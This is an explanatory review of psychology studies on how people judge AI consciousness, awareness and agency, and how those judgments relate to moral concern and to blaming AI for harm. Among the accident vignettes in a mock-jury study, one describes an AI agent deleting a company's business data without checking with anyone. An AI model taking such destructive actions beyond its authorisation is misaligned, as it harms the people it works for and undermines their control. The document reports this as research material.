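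Longin, Deroy and colleagues at LMU Munich tested the effect of a single word in experiments with 1,092 people, published in *Cognition*. According to idw's German press release *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (October 2026), some participants read short scenarios in which an AI responded more or less strongly to its surroundings, such as noises or people's emotions. Others read the same scenarios with a human in place of the AI.

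Ratings of both awareness and consciousness rose as the character became more responsive. Awareness ratings followed largely the same pattern for AIs and humans, but participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. Since the behavior was identical, the gap must come from what people believe about humans and machines in general. "Awareness" can mean little more than picking up information and reacting to it, which people readily attribute to a machine. "Consciousness" suggests an inner life, and responsive behavior does not seem to do much to convince people that a machine has one.

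Awareness ratings can also depend on what else people are asked. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a preprint with a design so similar that it may describe part of the same research, reports four studies with 719 people in the UK. When participants rated only awareness, their ratings rose with responsiveness for humans and machines alike. When they also rated consciousness, they gave the most responsive machines lower awareness ratings than equally responsive humans. Perhaps the consciousness question made them interpret "awareness" as inner life. Surveys that ask about several mental capacities together could be affected in the same way.

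The gap between current AI systems and humans may not fully explain why people deny that these systems are conscious. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint reporting five experiments with 3,455 people, participants imagined future systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they still rated these systems about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings were higher if experts said the system was conscious, if it had a body, if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain or if the participant had formed an emotional connection with it. The increase was largest when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories.

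Many participants gave the advanced systems very low ratings and many others gave very high ones, so the average, which was close to the ant's, may not reflect what most of them thought.

### Does using an AI change the ratings?

In the available studies, people who are more familiar with AI tend to attribute more mind and moral standing to it, even though they have seen it make mistakes. The trend-research firm TrendWatching reports that the more familiar Colombatto and Fleming's 300 participants were with ChatGPT, the more likely they were to attribute consciousness to it. Ladak and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI attributed slightly more moral patiency to it, even at the same levels of perceived agency and experience, but not more moral agency. Familiarity may not be the cause, because people who suspect that a chatbot has feelings may choose to spend more time with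 it.

In a preprint posted in March 2023, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone compared participants' ratings of agency and experience before and after they saw three short prompts with ChatGPT's replies. Both ratings increased, according to Ladak and colleagues. The preprint's title indicates that the increase depended on a person's general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

ChatGPT was then only a few months old, and many participants may never have seen what it could do. Three good replies could have surprised them but would not surprise people who use chatbots every day. Reading a few selected replies also differs from holding a conversation, which gives a chatbot more chances to be charming, repetitive or wrong.

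Reading a language model's responses may also affect how people see themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own agency and experience more highly afterward, but considered both capacities less uniquely human. This suggests that they attributed some of each to the model, although the ratings were about people.

Banks and Li recruited 46 members of the public at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie," a companion created in the Replika app. Most participants used language models at least weekly, but only two regularly used an AI companion. Before the chat, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" and half read that it had neither.

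On a 7-point scale for experience, participants rated AI in general at 2.31 before the conversation and Jackie at 2.29 afterward. Because the two ratings are of different things, they don't strictly measure change. Someone could have come to see more feeling in AI generally but little in Jackie. Still, 15 minutes with a chatbot designed for emotional support did not persuade the typical participant that it could feel. Reading that Jackie had a mind also made little difference. Experience ratings rose by 0.11 on average among people who had read this and fell by 0.22 among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

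The results for agency are hard to interpret. The average fell from 4.24 for AI in general to 3.92 for Jackie, but Banks and Li also report that agency scores rose in both groups. Missing answers from some participants complicate the comparison but seem unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

The study by Jacobs and colleagues and the one by Banks and Li therefore contradict each other less directly than they may appear to. Participants in the earlier study rated the same system twice, when it was new. Those who met Jackie were mostly regular users of language models, and they rated a different thing each time. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether their ratings change after months with the same companion, when they would have the most reason to revise a first impression.

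These ratings all record what people say when asked directly. Banks and Li review earlier research that used indirect measures, such as the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists developed for children. In this test, a character leaves the room, someone moves an object, and the participant says where the character will look for it on returning. A person who expects a robot to look in the original place is treating it as having a belief, even if the same person would deny that it has a mind. Banks and Li report that most indirect measures do not match what people explicitly say about robots, except for measures of feeling. People who respond to a machine as though it has emotions also tend to say that it has a mind.

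One explanation is that people see more mind in machines than they are willing to admit. Another is that talking about a robot's beliefs is a convenient way to predict what it will do. A chess player may likewise say that the computer wants to trade queens without supposing that it wants anything. The exception for feeling fits the second explanation fairly well. Attributing a belief to a robot helps predict where it will look, but attributing pain to it usually has no such use, so people who say a robot is in pain may be more likely to mean it.

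## Does seeing a mind in an AI lead people to protect it or blame it?

People who see more feeling in an AI also tend to think it deserves more moral concern, but surveys cannot show that one belief causes the other. Waytz and colleagues treat perceived mind as the cause of both protection and blame. If they are right, convincing people that a chatbot suffers should make them more protective of it, and convincing them that it plans and controls itself should make them more willing to blame it.

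Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, propose that each of these two judgments also weakens the other. In a theft, the thief and the victim are different people. Gray and Wegner think people carry such roles over into their other judgments of a person, so that someone known for doing good or evil seems less sensitive to pain and a victim seems less blameworthy. An AI notorious for harming people should therefore seem less able to suffer, and an AI that people regard as a victim should receive less blame.

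Typecasting seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, in which healthy adults ranked high on both agency and experience. Gray and Wegner answer that the same data also fit axes rotated by 45 degrees, with one measuring the overall amount of mind and the other running from experience to agency. Typecasting concerns the second axis.

The evidence for moral typecasting is uneven. In one of the seven studies, 69 people imagined that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. They held Sam less responsible if he was 5 than if he was 25, and thought Roger felt more pain if he was 5. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of a related result, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018. People held an adult who harmed a baby more responsible than a baby who harmed an adult, with d = 0.95, compared with 0.80 in the original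 study. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.) But people would hold adults more responsible than babies whether or not typecasting exists. The 2016 paper *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* tested the theory more directly and found that people attribute less agency to those who do harm, the opposite of what typecasting predicts.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people understand every wrong as an intentional agent making a patient suffer. When the agent or the patient is missing, people tend to infer one. If they are right, people would look for an intention behind an AI error that injures someone, possibly in the AI itself. People who think it is wrong to beat a robot for fun would tend to see the robot as suffering.

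Harmless wrongs are a serious objection to the theory. Many people condemn sex between siblings even when the siblings use protection and enjoy it, and they keep condemning it after every argument that it causes harm has failed. Gray and colleagues reply that people can sense a harm they explicitly deny, much as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can be terrified while knowing it is safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove unless there is separate evidence that people sense such harm. In one study they offer as evidence, people read about someone burning a flag and then rated how painful it is to stub a toe or cut a finger. The more immoral they thought flag burning was, the more painful they rated the injuries, but their ratings of how gross vinegar and sardines are did not change in the same way. Condemning something seems to bring pain to mind,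 but the study doesn't show whether these people thought the flag burning had made anyone suffer.

A different objection matters more for AI because it concerns which traits lead people to protect something. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, describe experiments by Sytsma and Machery, who asked people whether lethal research on various creatures was acceptable. For monkeys, only the capacity for experience mattered. For a newly discovered alien race, people objected more if the aliens had agency, and their capacity for experience made no difference. For a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect.

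Theriault and Young accept that agency may be a second source of moral standing, though they find it unclear how. They suggest that people feel they must answer a complaint from someone they consider rational, but will overrule a child who calls broccoli mistreatment. An AI that most people think feels nothing could still gain some protection this way if it seemed to have reasoned objections.

### Describing an AI as sentient or autonomous

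Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested cause and effect by varying descriptions of an AI. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant." The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze entered the room, it stopped its math calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterward. In matching descriptions, Corion lacked these capacities.

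Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 (741 and 1,451 people) varied both, so that Corion had both capacities, one or neither. Participants rated Corion's mind and how far they agreed with statements about AI in general, such as that robots and AIs deserve respect, that considerations of fairness apply to them, and that they may harm future generations.

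The table gives the effects as d. For Experiments 3 and 4, these are conversions from the published F statistics.

| Description of Corion | Effect on | Described alone (Exp. 1 or 2) | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentient | Support for treating AIs well | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Autonomous | Support for fairness to AIs | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 |
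| Sentient | Support for fairness to AIs | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Autonomous | Perceived threat from AIs | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentient | Perceived threat from AIs | 0.32 | under 0.1* | under 0.1* |
| Autonomous | Corion's perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Sentient | Corion's perceived autonomy | 1.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does. Experiment 3 supports this fairly well, but in the larger Experiment 4 the two effects were close, and when Corion had only one kind of description, autonomy had the larger effect. Their meta-analysis of all four experiments found average effects of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Those averages include ratings of Corion's mind, which showed by far the largest effects, so they are poor evidence about moral consideration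 in particular.

The effects on perceived threat are small, but their direction is clearer. Autonomy raised perceived threat in every experiment that varied it. Sentience raised perceived threat only in Experiment 2, where participants read nothing about autonomy and may have assumed that a sentient Corion would also act on its own.

Participants inferred sentience from autonomy and autonomy from sentience. Describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations in Experiment 2, and describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by 1.30 in Experiment 1. Both effects shrank by more than two-thirds when participants read about both capacities, so much of the overlap came from people filling in what the description left out. But people who had read that Corion could not act independently still rated it somewhat more autonomous if it was described as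 having feelings. A news story about a suffering chatbot would therefore probably make the chatbot seem more independent too, especially if the story did not mention its autonomy.

Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and in Experiment 4 it was no higher when Corion had both than when it had one. This fits Sytsma and Machery's view that either capacity can be a source of moral standing. The results do not support typecasting, under which autonomy might have reduced concern for AIs rather than increased it. But Gray and Wegner's typecasting theory is about those who do good or evil, and Corion did neither.

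The experiments show that changing beliefs about an AI's mind can change moral attitudes, though the attitudes changed much less than the beliefs. In Experiment 2, the sentient description raised Corion's perceived sentience by about 63 points out of 100, but support for treating AIs well rose by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. One likely reason is that the moral questions were about AIs in general, and someone could decide that Corion deserves respect without thinking that a voice assistant does.

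All participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped, which may have won it some sympathy in every version. The experiments measured opinions about how to treat AIs, not how participants actually treated them. Neither description had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI.

### Blaming a machine

Making a machine seem more humanlike can lead people to blame it less. In an early experiment from 2014, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. All of them had an accident that another driver caused. People blamed the humanized car less than the plain self-driving one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agency attracts blame. They also trusted it more.

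The circumstances probably explain much of this. The other driver was at fault, so people could easily excuse a car that seemed thoughtful and competent. If the car had run a red light, the same impression of competence could have led them to blame it more.

In 2018, Bigman and Gray asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions. Across nine studies about driving, law, medicine and the military, people generally did not, even when the decisions turned out well. Statistical mediation suggested that they objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor fully feel. Bigman and Gray also tried limiting the machine to giving advice and making it seem more expert or more able to feel. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate. Here people held a machine's perceived lack of mind against it before it had done anything wrong, which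 is different from blaming it afterward.

Studies of blame have mixed results. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

In their own experiment, published in November 2026, 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read about two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. After brief training in the legal tests for negligence, they divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.

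Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. The share of judgments that assigned it some fault varied widely by kind of accident, from about 40% for the manuscript and 37% for the deleted data to 16% for the kidnapping and under 10% for the diet plan.

At the end, participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life on agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain and pleasure). These ratings barely predicted how much fault participants had assigned. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.12 for agency (95% interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26).

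The study could have missed a stronger link. Two-thirds of participants gave their everyday AI zero for both pain and pleasure, and most assigned no fault to the AI in either case, so the answers varied little, which can weaken a correlation. The agency score also had a reliability of only 0.60, partly because it used just two questions. Correcting for that raises the correlation to about 0.15 and the top of its interval to about 0.32, so unreliable measurement alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship.

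A bigger problem is that participants rated one AI but assigned fault to another. A person may think the chatbot on their phone plans nothing, yet see an agent that deletes a company's files as acting on its own initiative. Some participants' explanations suggest this. One assigned most of the fault to the AI because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. Another assigned it less and wrote that it could do only what the deployer's settings allowed. The two seem to disagree about how much agency the AI in the case had, which the closing questions did not measure.

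The legal training may also have weakened the link. It directed participants' attention to whether each party took reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the harm was foreseeable. A participant could conclude that an AI had not taken reasonable care without thinking it had much of a mind.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user took on more than a negligible part of the AI's share. That figure overstates how much people shifted blame to the victim or the user, because everyone's share grows when the AI is removed and the other proportions stay the same. Suppose a participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Keeping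 the same proportions without the AI gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. One participant who started from those numbers instead chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which more than doubled the victim's share and cut the deployer's.

Blame shifted by more than rescaling would explain in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), toward only the victim in ten, only the user in thirteen and both in three. Some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give identical percentages when they answer a question twice, and no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list. If the shifts are real, they could cost victims money, because many American courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

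Participants placed considerable blame on the victims in these stories. When the AI was not on the list, they assigned the victim of the diet plan 64% of the fault on average. The researchers had written the victims as careless to varying degrees, and this carelessness evidently outweighed any tendency to excuse someone for having been hurt.

### When harm comes before mind

Moral judgments can also change how much mind people see. In four experiments, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (*The Harm-Made Mind*, 2013) found that people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after learning that someone had intentionally harmed it. This fits Gray, Young and Waytz's view that people who see a wrong tend to infer a victim.

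The effect reversed for conscious victims. In a fifth experiment, described in Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, one group read that a woman's boss had physically abused her, and another read a version without the abuse. The first group thought she was less aware and less able to feel pain than the second group did. Ward and colleagues connect this to dehumanization, the tendency to see less of a human mind in others, including victims.

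Harming a robot can apparently both raise and lower the mind people see in it. In a preregistered experiment with 317 people, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) found that people thought a robot more capable of pain if someone had harmed it. This belief led them to attribute more mind to the robot in general, but apart from that effect, harm lowered the mind they saw in it. Using pictures, Küster and Swiderska (2020) also found, in *Seeing the mind of robots*, that harm increased the mind people saw in artificial characters.

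Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Calling an act "harm" implies that its target can be harmed, so a reader may assume the robot feels pain just to make sense of the story. The reader would be inferring this from the wording, without necessarily feeling that a wrong requires a victim.

The reverse effect is compatible with the view that perceived mind changes moral judgment. Pauketat and colleagues assigned their descriptions of Corion at random, and all participants read the same story about the boss, so mistreatment can't explain the differences between groups. But the reverse effect could explain part of the correlation in surveys. For example, the thought of someone kicking a robot puppy may lead people to believe that the puppy feels pain.

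In 2010, Waytz and colleagues left open whether people eat cows because they see little mind in them or see little mind in them because they eat them. In an experiment that Gray and colleagues cite, people who had just eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews, which suggests that eating cows at least sometimes leads people to see less mind in them. People who depend on an AI for tedious work might have a similar motive to see little mind in it, in which case their low ratings would partly reflect how they already treat it.
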